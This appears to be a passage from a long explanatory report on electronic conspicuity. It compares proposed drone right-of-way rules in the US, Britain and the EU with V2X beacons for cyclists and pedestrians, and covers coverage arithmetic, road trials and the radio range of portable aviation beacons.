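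The proposed text lets an operator treat a place as shielded only "where no manned aircraft are expected to operate", so on a strict reading a power line beside a field sprayed by aircraft would not qualify. The FAA relies on the owner of the infrastructure, whose permission the drone operator needs, to know about the spraying. NAAA replies that an electric utility does not know which farmers have booked aircraft or when.

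NAAA reads too much into the proposal's mention of a "remote possibility" of meeting a crewed aircraft near infrastructure. It takes "remote" as the FAA's technical term for something that happens once in one to ten years and asks for the calculation behind it, but the phrase could just as well be ordinary English. Still, the FAA does seem to lack the figures. According to a June 2025 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general, which NAAA cites, the team writing the rule asked a colleague's office how often drones inspecting long infrastructure had met crewed aircraft. The office could supply the number of flights and hours, but it did not collect data on encounters that a human observer had dealt with.

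The proposal's two halves also conflict on aircraft that broadcast. NAAA explains that the drone rules would free a drone in a shielded area from yielding to anyone, while the amended general rules would still give priority to a crewed aircraft that broadcasts. Each pilot could correctly believe that the other had to yield. AOPA reads the FAA's explanatory text as giving the drone priority. In *FAA Proposes UAS Flight Restriction Areas Over Critical Infrastructure*, NAAA also sees a conflict between this proposal and a newer FAA proposal that would restrict drone flights over some of the same kinds of site.

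AVweb's *Drone Encounters With Ag Aircraft Increase In 2025 Season* reports that 20% of crop-dusting operators had unsafe encounters with drones in 2025, under the current rules. The operators reported these encounters themselves and have an interest in the outcome, but their trade group, the National Agricultural Aviation Association, represents 1,082 operators who spray crops with drones as well as 1,560 who use crewed aircraft.

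### What sensors on drones can do

Drone companies disagree about whether their drones should have to detect aircraft that don't broadcast. Amazon told the FAA that all Part 108 drones should have this ability, which also helps them avoid birds, kites and other obstacles. Wing opposed a requirement, arguing that the safety benefit would not justify the sensors' added weight and complexity in every use.

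Ambrose notes that the large companies in favour of a mandate tend to fly with a detection system already. A mandate would cost them little and their rivals more, so they don't support it purely for safety reasons. Amazon's MK30 drones also weigh over 50 pounds, so a camera or radar is a smaller share of the load.

GAO compared the available technologies by interviewing the FAA and 24 companies, associations, research groups and government bodies.

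| Technology | What it can detect | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADS-B receiver | Aircraft that broadcast | Detects them a few miles away, with position and speed | Works poorly around hills; GPS jamming or false signals can mislead it |
| Cameras, on the drone or the ground | Any aircraft in view | All-round view; one manufacturer says they can outperform a human observer | Cloud; trouble telling aircraft from birds |
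| Microphones | Aircraft with an engine or propeller running | Can identify the type of aircraft by its sound | Wind and road noise; extra weight |
| Ground radar | Any aircraft in range | Works day and night | Short range; hard to move |
| Remote ID, the identity signal that drones already send | Drones, if the pilot has a receiver | Already on drones | Range varies greatly between units; not designed for avoiding collisions |

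One company's drones combine an ADS-B receiver with microphones and steer away automatically when either detects an aircraft. Pilots' groups told GAO that pairing an ADS-B receiver with another sensor is the safest option for now. The FAA agreed that a second sensor helps when the first one fails.

Transportation Department officials told GAO that ADS-B alone is not a reliable way for drones to detect and avoid aircraft. The FAA, which is part of that department, has proposed letting drones rely on broadcasts across most low airspace. GAO's comparison of sensors is based on what people in the industry said and gives no miss rates, so it doesn't show how much safer a second sensor would make a drone.

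Drone operators object that a heavier drone does more damage in a collision, but a rough calculation suggests that the effect is small. Suppose that a 5 kg drone carries an extra half-kilogram of sensors. At the same speed it has 10% more energy, so if damage rises in line with energy, the sensors reduce the total damage from collisions with aircraft when

(1 − *s*) × 1.1 < 1

where *s* is the share of those collisions that they prevent. Any *s* above about 9% is enough. The heavier drone would also do more damage when it fell on someone, which the formula leaves out. The stronger argument is commercial, since half a kilogram of sensors takes up capacity that could have carried a parcel or a larger battery.

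Sensors don't guarantee safety either. On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 drones crashed into the same crane in Arizona minutes apart. Nobody was hurt. AOPA did not speculate about the cause but said the crashes raised questions about drone operators' collision-avoidance technology.

Much of the drone industry favors the general mandate that the FAA rejected. The Commercial Drone Alliance, a trade group, wants every crewed aircraft below 500 feet to carry ADS-B Out or a portable alternative, and in return would have drones yield to aircraft that carry either one. The Small UAV Coalition would let crewed aircraft keep their priority below 500 feet only if they carry one of these devices. NBAA (2025), which represents business aviation, wants all aircraft, including drones, to be electronically detectable, but with small portable devices instead of full ADS-B.

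### Britain

The CAA's plan for compulsory beacons below 10,000 feet resembles the Commercial Drone Alliance's request but covers a much greater range of heights. If nearly all civil aircraft transmitted, drones flown beyond their pilots' sight could fly outside the closed airspace where they mostly operate now.

The CAA's consultation closed in September 2026. The plan remains a proposal, and the CAA can't impose the requirement itself because ministers would have to change the law.

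It is hard to explain a mandate up to 10,000 feet by parcel drones alone. Most small drones in Britain have to stay below 400 feet, so a glider at 5,000 feet will not meet one. Gliders do come down to land, and larger drones may fly higher, but the height limit makes most sense if the mandate is also meant to help crewed aircraft avoid each other. If it protects glider and aeroplane pilots from one another, drone companies can reasonably say they shouldn't bear the whole cost.

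Aircraft owners would pay under the current plan. From 2020 to 2024 the government refunded half the price of a beacon bought voluntarily, up to £250. At the British Gliding Association's prices, the refund would have cut the price of a £650 carry-on unit to £400 but covered only 5% of a £5,000 installation. Unless ministers revive the refunds, owners who bought nothing before 2024 would have to pay full price if beacons became compulsory.

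Many glider pilots have already paid for FLARM, a collision-warning device that gliders use to detect each other by short-range radio. Drones that receive only ADS-B signals can't detect it. If the British mandate accepts only ADS-B, these pilots will have to buy a second transmitter, which will mainly help other people detect them unless it also has a receiver.

One suggestion in the British debate is a levy on drone operators to pay for the beacons. Equipping 10,000 aircraft with £650 units would cost £6.5 million, or 65p a flight if spread over ten million drone flights. But aircraft owners would need the money at the start, when drone companies have made few flights, so the government or the companies would have to advance it. If the industry stayed small, the levy would raise too little, and the public or the pilots would end up paying for a system with few users.

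### The European Union

In the EU, the requirement depends on where an aircraft flies. Since January 2023, rule SERA.6005(c) of the Standardised European Rules of the Air has applied in *U-space*, which is airspace that a member state designates for large numbers of drones and where companies provide digital traffic services to drone operators. Crewed aircraft in U-space must continuously make themselves electronically detectable to those companies, unless they are receiving an air traffic control service.

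The service companies receive the signal and pass the aircraft's position to drone operators, who must act to avoid a collision. A crewed aircraft transmits to enter U-space, but it keeps its priority over drones in the rest of the sky. Where U-space lies inside controlled airspace, the controller can close part of it to drones when a crewed aircraft needs to pass through.

The EU's aviation safety agency accepts three ways of complying. A pilot can use a certified ADS-B transmitter, carry a device that broadcasts on a licence-free radio band around 860 MHz, or run an application that reports the aircraft's position over the mobile-phone network. The last two use *ADS-L* (the L stands for "light"), a simplified message format that the agency published in 2022. It includes position, altitude and speed, and doesn't require the certified equipment that air traffic control needs.

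ADS-L is cheap because it uses hardware that many pilots already own. FLARM works in the same radio band, so its makers can add the new format with a software update, and a phone costs nothing extra for a pilot who already carries one. But the licence-free band permits only low power, and phone coverage can be patchy in the air because masts point their signals at the ground. These limits matter less in the EU than they would in the United States, because the service company needs to pick up the signal only inside a limited area and can put receivers there.

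The main advantage for glider pilots is that they can avoid the cost by flying elsewhere. This is practical only while U-space is rare, and member states have been slow to designate any. A zone over a gliding club's airfield would give its members much the same choice as the British plan. The state must assess the risks and consult other airspace users before it creates a zone, so the club would at least have a chance to object to that particular one.

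The EU's approach still depends on everyone in the zone taking part. If a lost pilot without a beacon wanders in, the service company may have nothing to pass on to the drone operator, who would then know no more than Wing's operator would in Texas.

| | Who must transmit | Who must detect | Who pays | Who is excused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (proposed) | Nobody new, but crewed aircraft that don't transmit lose priority over drones in most low airspace | Drones detect aircraft that broadcast, and also those that don't in class B and C airspace and over the densest areas; elsewhere, pilots who don't broadcast must look out for drones | Owners who want to keep priority buy beacons; drone operators buy receivers and, in some places, other sensors | Aircraft using airports or heliports, in class B or C airspace or over the densest areas keep priority without a beacon |
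| Britain (proposed) | Nearly all civil aircraft below 10,000 feet | Drone operators, by receiving the broadcasts | Aircraft owners; the refund of up to £250 ended in 2024 | Military aircraft; flights above 10,000 feet |
| European Union (in force since 2023) | Crewed aircraft in U-space | Service companies collect the positions; drone operators must act on them | Aircraft owners, though a phone or an updated FLARM may be enough; drone operators pay for the traffic service | Aircraft under air traffic control; everyone outside U-space |

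## Which transmitters have been proposed for motorcyclists, cyclists and pedestrians?

Companies have proposed beacons that let cars detect motorcyclists, cyclists and pedestrians, and a few are on sale. Most use *V2X* (vehicle-to-everything), a family of standards for short-range radio messages between vehicles, roadside equipment and other road users. No country appears to require any of the three groups to carry a transmitter for this purpose, and cars in the United States, Europe and Japan don't have to carry receivers.

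### How V2X works

Kenney (2026), in *Safer Mobility Through V2X Communication*, a talk from one of Toyota's American research laboratories, describes how cars use the system.

1. A unit in the car works out its position from satellite signals and reads speed, acceleration and braking from the car's own sensors.
2. It puts these into a *Basic Safety Message*, along with the time, the car's heading and size, and its recent and predicted path. The message contains no name or number plate.
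3. It signs the message with a digital certificate, which lets receivers check that an authorised device sent the message and that nobody has altered it. The certificate is a temporary pseudonym, and the unit changes it often to make tracking harder.
4. It broadcasts the message in all directions, straight to any receiver in range, without using a phone mast.
5. Each receiving car compares the sender's path with its own. If the two are likely to meet, it warns the driver or brakes.

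Crash avoidance needs about ten messages a second, according to NHTSA's 2024 report to Congress, *Research on Connected Vehicle Technology*. At that rate, a car travelling at 50 km/h moves about 1.4 metres between messages.

The standards specify what a device transmits but mostly leave carmakers to decide what a car does with the messages. A cyclist with a working beacon could therefore ride beside a car that has a receiver but ignores bicycles. A ship's crew can similarly filter yachts off the AIS display.

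A motorcycle can carry much the same unit as a car. For cyclists and pedestrians, standards bodies have written shorter messages, called the Personal Safety Message in the United States and the VRU Awareness Message in Europe. VRU stands for *vulnerable road user*, someone on the road without a vehicle body around them. A device that only transmits is simpler and cheaper than one that also receives, but it can't warn the person carrying it about an approaching car.

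A phone could send its position to nearby cars directly or through the mobile network. Sending it directly requires a radio that works in the 5.9 GHz band, which most countries with V2X have set aside for it, and ordinary phones don't transmit V2X messages there. On the network route, the phone sends its position to a server, which passes it to nearby cars. FCC (2024), the American radio regulator's order on V2X, treats this route as separate from the direct one. The network route works with phones people already own, but it needs mobile coverage, adds delay and reaches only drivers who use a connected service.

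### Motorcycles

BMW, Honda and Yamaha founded the Connected Motorcycle Consortium in 2016, and other manufacturers joined later. In 2020 it published a common specification so that motorcycles of different makes could exchange messages with cars. One of its main aims is to prevent crashes in which a car turns across the path of an oncoming motorcycle because the driver hasn't noticed it or has misjudged its speed.

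Motorcyclists are the easiest of the three groups to equip, because a motorcycle has its own electrical supply and a transmitter would raise its price by a smaller percentage than a bicycle's. Their movements are also easier to predict. According to *Vulnerable Road User Protection* (2020), a paper from 5GAA, an association of carmakers and telecoms companies, motorcyclists mostly move with the traffic and signal their turns.

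Manufacturers set up the consortium, while riders' organisations have concentrated on whether cars can detect motorcycles. The American Motorcyclist Association has pressed regulators to make sure that automated vehicles can do so, and the Federation of European Motorcyclists' Associations has taken a similar position. Besides fairness, they have a practical reason. Motorcycles can stay in use for decades, so even if every new one had a transmitter starting tomorrow, most motorcycles on the road would lack one for years.

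### Bicycles

In January 2018 Ford, the bicycle maker Trek and Tome, a Detroit software company, announced a project to let bicycles communicate with cars. Tome's director of engineering, Angela Fessler, explains in the League of Michigan Bicyclists' *B2V Tech* (2022) that the rider's device would send its speed, position, acceleration and heading to the car, whose safety system would use them to warn the driver or take some other action. Fessler thought beacons were still "a bit of a ways ahead" but would not take another 20 years.

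The European bicycle industry backed the idea early. The Register's *Slap visibility beacons on bikes so they can chat to auto autos* reports that Manuel Marsilio of the Confederation of the European Bicycle Industry said in a speech at the 2018 Geneva Motor Show that bicycles "will definitely have to communicate with other vehicles", because they were the hardest thing for vehicle systems to detect. Steve Garidis of the Bicycle Association of Great Britain agreed. Both organisations represent companies that make and sell bicycles. The European Cyclists' Federation, which represents riders, opposed making people carry such devices.

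A larger alliance followed in 2023, when bicycle, car and technology firms formed the Coalition for Cyclist Safety. A press release by Stromer, a Swiss e-bike maker, lists the coalition's partners, including Audi, Volkswagen's software company Cariad, Trek, Bosch, Shimano, the chip maker Qualcomm and Deutsche Telekom. The coalition planned to start in the United States and Canada and then expand to Europe. Every partner on Stromer's list is a company, although the coalition describes itself as a place for industry, policymakers and advocacy groups to work together.

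Audi, the Swiss bicycle maker BMC and the start-up Spoke Safety invited journalists to California to see five common types of crash staged with connected bicycles, according to Cycling Weekly's *Could this technology be the answer to less car-bike conflict?* The OBU Lite, described in Traffic Technology Today's *Commsignia announces connectivity for bicycles and e-scooters*, transmits the rider's position and direction and warns the rider with a light, a sound or a vibration. The chip company Autotalks has a handlebar device, ZooZ, that alerts a cyclist when a V2X-equipped vehicle is a danger.

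Cycling Weekly's *Canyon e-bikes will be able to talk to cars* reports that Canyon, a German bicycle maker, planned to have e-bikes with V2X by the end of 2026. *Bringing V2X Connectivity to Micromobility*, a page by the electronics supplier Murata, still describes Canyon's V2X bicycle as a demonstrator. E-bikes are the natural place to start because they already have a large battery.

Retail prices for these units are hard to find, perhaps because suppliers mainly want bicycle makers to build them in. The cost to a cyclist is therefore much harder to estimate than the cost to a British glider pilot, who would pay £650. Kenney says that devices for vulnerable road users are very cost-sensitive and that suppliers are working on cheaper ones.

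The easiest scheme for an ordinary cyclist to join in 2026 needs no V2X radio. On 10 November, Garmin and the navigation app Waze launched cyclist alerts for drivers, according to Sood (2026), in *Waze's new Garmin-powered feature could make roads a lot safer for cyclists*. A rider with a compatible Garmin bicycle computer or watch turns on live tracking and agrees to share the ride. Nearby drivers who use Waze then get a notification and see a moving bicycle icon on the map, but not the rider's name or exact route. The alerts stop when the ride ends.

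Drivers can get the alerts without buying a new car, which is a big advantage over V2X. But the alerts go to the driver's phone or dashboard screen, and the announcement doesn't mention any connection to the car's brakes. The rider needs a Garmin device, which typically costs a few hundred dollars, and the driver must be using Waze. Sood notes that cyclists without a Garmin don't appear.

### Pedestrians and their phones

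Phones are the obvious beacon for pedestrians because so many people already carry one. In 2021, Honda and the phone company SoftBank began testing communication between cars and pedestrians' phones at a Honda proving ground in Hokkaido, Japan. In one test, a car's camera detected a pedestrian who seemed about to step into the road, and the car sent an alert to the pedestrian's phone. In another, the car couldn't detect the pedestrian directly, so it used the network to check for people through nearby phones and other cars.

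New York City tried a phone application for pedestrians in a federal pilot programme, and USDOT's *Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program* (2024) shows people testing it on a closed lot in Manhattan. It helped blind and partially sighted people use signalled crossings, so its main purpose was to give pedestrians information rather than to make them detectable to cars.

The most useful account of why phones are difficult to use as beacons comes from a paper by 5GAA, whose members would gain if phones were used this way. The phone has to detect whether its owner is walking, cycling or sitting in a bus, and whether the owner still has it, and this constant sensing drains the battery. Too many false warnings would annoy drivers and lead them to ignore the warnings.

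The hardest problems are locating people and predicting their movements. To tell whether someone is on the kerb or in the road, the system must locate them to within about 0.1 metres. Ordinary satellite positioning in a phone is often several metres out, and worse between tall buildings. A pavement may be only two metres wide, so a car that relied on such a phone would have to warn its driver about everyone on the pavement or risk missing someone in the road.

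Better positioning would not solve the second problem. 5GAA proposes a warning four seconds before a collision and considers anything under two seconds much less useful. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 5.6 metres in four seconds, so someone about to be hit in the nearest lane is usually still on the pavement when the warning is due, and may not have decided to cross. 5GAA concluded in 2020 that direct phone-to-car warnings were not ready and that predicting pedestrians' paths needed more research. Six years later, Kenney's talk still describes phones only as something pedestrians "might" use.

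### What governments have done

The 2021 US infrastructure act alarmed many cyclists. *'Beaconisation' will heap further blame on cyclists and pedestrians* (2021), an article by ETA, a British company that sells cycle insurance, repeated a *Forbes* report that the act had officially endorsed beacons for bicycles and pedestrians.

Section 24219 is much narrower. Congress gave NHTSA 180 days to expand its vehicle-to-pedestrian research to cover cyclists and other vulnerable road users, and two years to publish a report on the findings. The report had to consider whether the radio spectrum already set aside for connected vehicles could also serve these road users. The section doesn't require road users to carry beacons or carmakers to install receivers. Other parts of the act funded grants, some of which paid for warning equipment at bus stops and junctions.

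NHTSA's February 2024 report was discouraging about whether there is enough radio spectrum for these devices. In tests, radio performance dropped off with 250 devices within 300 metres of one another, and a large city crossing can hold more than 250 people at one change of the lights. Transmitting less often can help, but the delay could reduce the safety benefit. 5GAA suggests letting one device transmit for a whole group. NHTSA expects no shortage of spectrum in the near or medium term, since few people have the devices.

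The amount of spectrum is the result of a political decision. *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (FCC, 2024) reports that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had reserved 75 MHz for connected vehicles about 20 years before it concluded, in 2020, that the promised services had not materialised. It gave 45 MHz to Wi-Fi, kept 30 MHz for vehicles, and replaced the original technology, DSRC, with the newer cellular V2X. The final rules took effect on 11 February 2025. FCC (2025) confirms that new licences cover only cellular V2X and that the remaining DSRC roadside units must stop operating on 14 December 2026.

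DSRC and cellular V2X can't communicate with each other, so anyone who had bought a DSRC beacon would now own a useless one. Future buyers face some of the same risk because the FCC declined to name a particular version of cellular V2X, although Autotalks had told it that successive versions don't work together. The FCC said it expects manufacturers to keep their equipment compatible.

American policy on cars has been just as unsteady. NHTSA decided in 2014 to pursue a requirement for V2X in new cars, but the plan had been abandoned by 2017. General Motors began selling cars with V2X that year. Toyota announced in 2018 that it would follow in 2021, then paused, citing regulatory uncertainty. The table shows the current situation, using Kenney's figures.

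| Region | Direct V2X technology | Equipped vehicles | Roadside units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | Based on Wi-Fi, 5.9 GHz | More than 2.5 million since 2019 | About 10,000 |
| Japan | Based on Wi-Fi, 760 MHz | More than 700,000 since 2015 | Not given |
| China | Cellular, 5.9 GHz | About 100,000 | Not given |
| United States | Cellular, 5.9 GHz | Very few | Thousands |

The European Union has roughly 250 million cars, so even in the leading region a cyclist's beacon would reach only about one car in a hundred. The beacon would have to use the European technology, and the car's software would have to handle messages from bicycles.

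Government Executive's *Cars that talk* (2024) reports that in August 2024 the US Transportation Department published a plan to deploy V2X nationwide by 2036, with grants to help states. Kenney summarises the targets as 20% of intersections by 2028 and 75% by 2036, with six carmakers taking part by then. By March 2026, 31 states had some direct V2X, and the department intended to update the plan. The targets apply to roads and carmakers, and there are none for cyclists or pedestrians.

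The newest US proposal puts the duty on cars. In May 2026 a House committee approved the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which ITS America's *Summary of Surface Transportation Reauthorization Legislation* (2026) describes along with two related transport bills. One section would have NHTSA issue a rule within three years requiring cars to brake automatically for bicycles and motorcycles. The existing US rule covers only vehicles and pedestrians. The section is named after Magnus White, a 17-year-old racing cyclist whom a driver killed in Colorado in 2023. The summary lists no requirement for anyone to carry a beacon. None of the three bills had passed the full House by the end of May.

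The European standards body ETSI completed its message specifications for vulnerable road users in 2020. They set the format for anyone who chooses to transmit. Euro NCAP has tested automatic braking for motorcyclists since 2023. Safety ratings like Euro NCAP's could give carmakers a reason to install V2X receivers, and Kenney counts them among the strong incentives available. The ratings apply only to cars, so they can't require anything of cyclists.

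China comes closest to a mandate. Its national standard for electric bicycles, in force since September 2025, requires satellite positioning and a communication module on bicycles for commercial use, such as deliveries, but private buyers can decline them. The module reports to a monitoring service and does not alert nearby cars, though the government could extend its purpose fairly easily because it already requires the hardware.

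### The case against beacons

Objections to such transmitters predate most of the products. In 2017 the transport news site Streetsblog USA responded to a radio report about Anthony Rowe, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who had fitted a bicycle with instruments to help cars predict its movements. Rowe said he would not want to ride it every day but expected a phone to do the job eventually. Streetsblog accepted such equipment for testing but argued that automated vehicles on public streets should have to rely on their own sensors.

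In a policy paper quoted by Streetsblog, the European Cyclists' Federation asked, "Should we also equip children walking to school?" The federation wanted lower speeds, fewer cars and separate cycle paths in cities, measures it said were already known to work.

Children are the hardest case for a beacon scheme. A subsidy could make the device free for poor families, but a six-year-old will still forget it or let the battery run down. Adults lose things too, and Streetsblog mentioned old people, poor people and anyone who has lost a phone. *Forbes* had raised the problem of people who can't afford the technology. The essay *Biden's bicycle beacons* goes further and argues that owning a beacon becomes virtually compulsory, even though no law requires it, if people without one are in more danger. The proposed American drone rule would put glider pilots in much the same position.

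ETA is mainly worried about blame, because it expects a person without a tracker to be held partly responsible for a collision, as has already happened to people without high-visibility clothing. No country has yet had to settle whether courts would do the same for people without beacons.

The historian Peter Norton, whom the League of Michigan Bicyclists quotes, worries that drivers who believe the car is watching for cyclists may pay less attention themselves. If the car then detects cyclists poorly, cyclists end up in more danger than before. This objection would apply even if beacons were free and everyone had one.

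Some cyclists' organisations have opposed working with the industry, but the League of American Bicyclists helped Argo AI, a self-driving company that has since closed, write six guidelines for automated cars. They include treating cyclists as a separate category of object, expecting typical cyclist behaviour, and slowing down when the situation is uncertain. All six apply to the cars rather than to cyclists. The League of Michigan Bicyclists took no side on beacons and promised to speak up for cyclists with and without them.

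### The person behind the lorry

The best argument for radio is still that it can reveal people hidden from a car's sensors, such as a cyclist behind a lorry. Frank (2024), writing for Ars Technica, describes a chip in an e-bike that broadcasts the bike's location, so that a car could warn its driver about a cyclist out of sight. Most of the objections above don't address this argument. If cars relied only on their own sensors, as Streetsblog says they should, the hidden cyclist would have no protection except the driver's caution.

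Caution can be enough at 30 km/h or less, but many city streets have higher limits, and people also step out on faster roads. The industry prefers beacons, perhaps because slower traffic delays every driver, while only the owner pays for a beacon.

Kenney calls V2X a complement to sensors, and proponents don't claim that beacons should replace them. A car with both would be safer than a car with only one. Objectors fear that once beacons are common, they will replace sensors, and the proposed American drone rule gives them some reason for this fear. The House bill on bicycle braking would make replacement less likely on the road if it became law, because cars would have to brake for cyclists whether or not the cyclists carried beacons.

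The argument from the hidden cyclist shows that someone has to transmit, but not that it has to be the cyclist. 5GAA's own example of a hidden person is a child without a phone.

### Roadside units that transmit for others

In 5GAA's example, a unit beside the crossing detects the child with a camera, radar or lidar and broadcasts a warning to approaching cars. It can also flash a light or sound a siren to warn the child. Kenney calls this arrangement a *proxy* and says Japan already uses it. SAE, the American engineering standards body, is writing a standard message for it. The FAA's ground stations do much the same for some aircraft without ADS-B.

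The proxy can also be a vehicle. 5GAA suggests that a city or the police could authorise a school bus to transmit the number, speed and direction of the children getting off it. A truck could do the same for road workers. Volvo's electric models can warn other cars about hazards such as pedestrians, according to *Now your Volvo can talk to other cars* (Jervis, 2026). A car with a clear view of a cyclist could then alert another car that can't see the cyclist, and the cyclist would need no equipment.

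With roadside units, the public pays for detection and drivers pay for receivers. 5GAA expected governments would need to contribute, because payments from pedestrians and cyclists alone might not support a service. It also listed advertising, toll rebates and lower car insurance premiums as possible funding sources. The US government offered $40 million for connected-vehicle projects in October 2023 and up to $6 million in prizes for systems that make intersections safer. One of the 2026 House bills would let states spend federal road-safety money on digital alerts.

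The method has three drawbacks. It works only where someone has installed a unit, and most streets will never have one. A roadside camera, like a car's, can fail to recognise an unusual pedestrian, although its unchanging background helps. The method also uses a lot of spectrum, because each car and roadside unit that sees the same cyclist may broadcast a message about that cyclist. NHTSA warns that one person could generate dozens of messages, and it concluded that the 30 MHz available in the United States is not enough for this kind of sharing to deliver its full benefits.

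Tome built a simpler version for people without beacons, a prototype road sign nicknamed Mr. Blinky. It used cameras and lidar to look for pedestrians and cyclists, and flashed when it detected a cyclist. Fessler said the same equipment could transmit a message to cars on the cyclist's behalf. The light warns any driver who looks at it, including the great majority whose cars have no V2X receiver.

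## How much protection does a beacon give, and what happens to those without one?

The protection that a beacon gives depends partly on the device but mainly on how many other people have joined the scheme.

### The arithmetic of carriage

The *carriage rate* is the share of a group that actually carries a working device. If a share *c* of cyclists transmit, a share *r* of cars listen, and they meet at random, the share of encounters in which the car receives a signal is

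*c* × *r*

If 30% of cyclists transmit and half of cars listen, at most 15% of encounters are covered. In mutual schemes, such as FLARM for gliders, two craft detect each other only if both carry the same device. If a share *p* of craft carry it, coverage is *p*². In a one-way scheme where every machine has to listen, coverage equals the share of people or craft that carry a beacon.

| Carriage rate | Every machine listens | Half of machines listen | Mutual scheme |
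|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 30% | 30% | 15% | 9% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 90% | 90% | 45% | 81% |

How much early buyers benefit depends on the scheme. If every car can detect beacons, the first cyclist to buy one gets its full benefit that day. In a mutual scheme, where both parties need a device, coverage is 1% of encounters when 10% of people carry one, while raising that share from 80% to 90% adds 17 percentage points to coverage. On European roads, where only about 1% of cars have V2X, putting beacons on 30% of bicycles would cover at most 0.3% of encounters between cars and bicycles.

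People don't meet at random, though, which can help a mutual scheme. The *Annual Safety Review 2023* (2024) from Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) lists 39 mid-air collisions in UK airspace from 2003 to 2023. Fifteen were between gliders and 14 between powered private aircraft, but only two were between a glider and a powered aircraft other than its tug. If 90% of gliders and 10% of powered aircraft carried FLARM, it would cover 81% of meetings between gliders but only 9% of meetings between a glider and a powered aircraft. This supports the BGA's argument that gliders already have the device that suits their main risk, although FLARM doesn't help a drone that has no receiver for it.

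The share of aircraft with working beacons also limits how much beacons can reduce risk. The CAA's *Electronic Conspicuity (EC) Consolidated Study Report* (2025), prepared by consultants and QinetiQ, assumes that beacons could cut collision risk by a factor of up to 100 if the supporting systems work well, but gives no measured figure. A factor of 100 means preventing 99 of every 100 potential collisions. If 95% of pilots complied with a mandate and their devices worked 95% of the time, coverage would be about 90%, and the risk could fall by a factor of ten at most, or less once the exempt military aircraft are counted.

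### Road trials

The US government paid for trials of connected vehicles in New York, Tampa and Wyoming. New York's system warned drivers about pedestrians in crossings, but the pedestrians needed no beacon because thermal cameras detected them (USDOT project summary, 2022). USDOT's *NYC Connected Vehicle Pilot Found That 83 Percent of Participants Felt Safer* (2022) covers people who tried the city's crossing app for blind and partially sighted people, but their feeling safer doesn't show that any car avoided a pedestrian.

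Tampa's toll-road authority equipped more than 1,100 volunteer drivers. Mass Transit's *Tampa Hillsborough Expressway Authority concludes THEA CV Pilot project* repeats the authority's claim that the trial prevented 21 potential pedestrian crashes and 17 potential vehicle collisions. The authority's planning director said that every alert represented a person who had avoided an incident. This is an overstatement, since many drivers would have braked anyway. Measuring how many crashes the alerts prevented would require a comparison with similar drivers who got no warnings.

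Drivers were lukewarm about the warnings in a survey summarised by USDOT (2022). About half of those who had received a pedestrian warning thought it helped them avoid a collision. Between 39% and 49% thought the same of warnings about the vehicle ahead, but most also got unnecessary warnings, which they found distracting. Only 13 to 41 people answered for each type of warning.

*Keeping the Green Wave Going*, an ITS Digest update written during the trial, lists too few equipped vehicles and problems with pedestrian apps among the things that limited the trial's results. The warning about cars turning in front of streetcars had not yet been triggered. If 100,000 cars used the area, 1,100 equipped cars would be 1.1% of them, and two cars meeting at random would both be equipped about once in 8,000 times.

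A warning also has to change what the driver does. In Wyoming, half of the drivers who got a warning about roadworks or winter weather slowed down, according to USDOT's *Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program (2024 Update)* (2024). If drivers responded to cyclist alerts at the same rate, the 15% coverage above would produce a reaction in 7.5% of encounters. A car that brakes by itself would not depend on the driver's reaction, but its maker would have to trust the signal enough to let it trigger the brakes.

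That trust depends on accurate positioning. Phones meet neither 5GAA's 0.1-metre target nor the half-metre accuracy that *Enhancing Vulnerable Road User Safety* (2020), a survey of the technology, gives for most collision-avoidance uses. Even with regional correction signals, satellite positioning is accurate only to within one to two metres. If a pedestrian walks along the pavement one metre from the kerb, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 metres, a car would place this person in the road 25% of the time. With a standard deviation of half a metre, it would do so about 2% of the time. On a street with 200 such pedestrians, that would mean about five false alarms instead of 50.

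Tests in easy conditions hide this problem. *Implementation and Evaluation of a Cooperative Vehicle-to-Pedestrian Safety Application* (2018) tested a phone in an open car park, in clear view of the car, using a tripod instead of a pedestrian for safety. The researchers averaged the phone's position over time and found an insignificant error, as they expected without buildings nearby. *Reducing Unnecessary Alerts in Pedestrian Protection Systems Based on P2V Communications* (2024) uses a stricter method, checking the phone's position against a high-accuracy receiver to identify errors that could cause false or missed warnings.

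In dense streets, poor satellite reception can also delay a warning, according to *Assessing Localization Technologies for Pedestrian Collision Avoidance* (2026). A car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres for each second of delay. *V2P Collision Warnings for Distracted Pedestrians* (2025) notes that many studies rely on simulations or laboratory tests, and that few field tests compare a phone alert with a horn or tram bell. The comparison matters because a horn reaches people without phones.

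### What the British aviation study measured

The CAA study tested how well portable aviation beacons work when pilots carry them as they do in practice. The team measured two devices in a radio test chamber, first alone and then with one of five volunteers of different heights and weights standing in the way. The table shows the range in the direction the body blocked, as a share of the unobstructed range.

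| Gap between device and body | Device 1 | Device 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 7% |
| 10 cm | 18% | 14% |
| 25 cm | 30% | 27% |
| 50 cm | 40% | 34% |

A pilot's body shortens the range of a device pressed against it only on the far side, so a pilot who tests the device with a friend in any other direction would notice nothing. In flight trials between drones with 20-watt transmitters, researchers put the useful limit at about 10 nautical miles. A device with that range, pressed against the body, would reach 0.7 to 0.9 miles on the far side. Two aircraft closing at a combined 200 knots cover that distance in 13 to 16 seconds, barely more than the 12.5 seconds the FAA allows for a pilot to react. Moving the device half a metre away from the body extends the warning to over a minute.

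No single mounting position worked best. The team modelled a glider, a helicopter and two light aeroplanes, and found that an antenna under the fuselage mostly covers the space below, while one on top mostly covers the space above. In flights with a real aeroplane, a device in the nose did clearly better than one in the right-hand window. Detection patterns differed even between repeated circles at the same distance, probably because wind and turbulence changed the aircraft's angle. The study therefore recommended guidance for pilots and rejected a general rule on where to put the antenna.

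Differences in transmitter power can be more misleading. Airliners typically transmit at 150 to 250 watts, so a glider pilot with a 20-watt beacon may detect an airliner from about three times as far away as the airliner could detect the beacon with an equally good receiver. The pilot sees the airliner on a screen and may assume that its crew can see the glider too. A stronger beacon would narrow the gap, but it would also add to congestion on the frequency and could drown out weaker devices.

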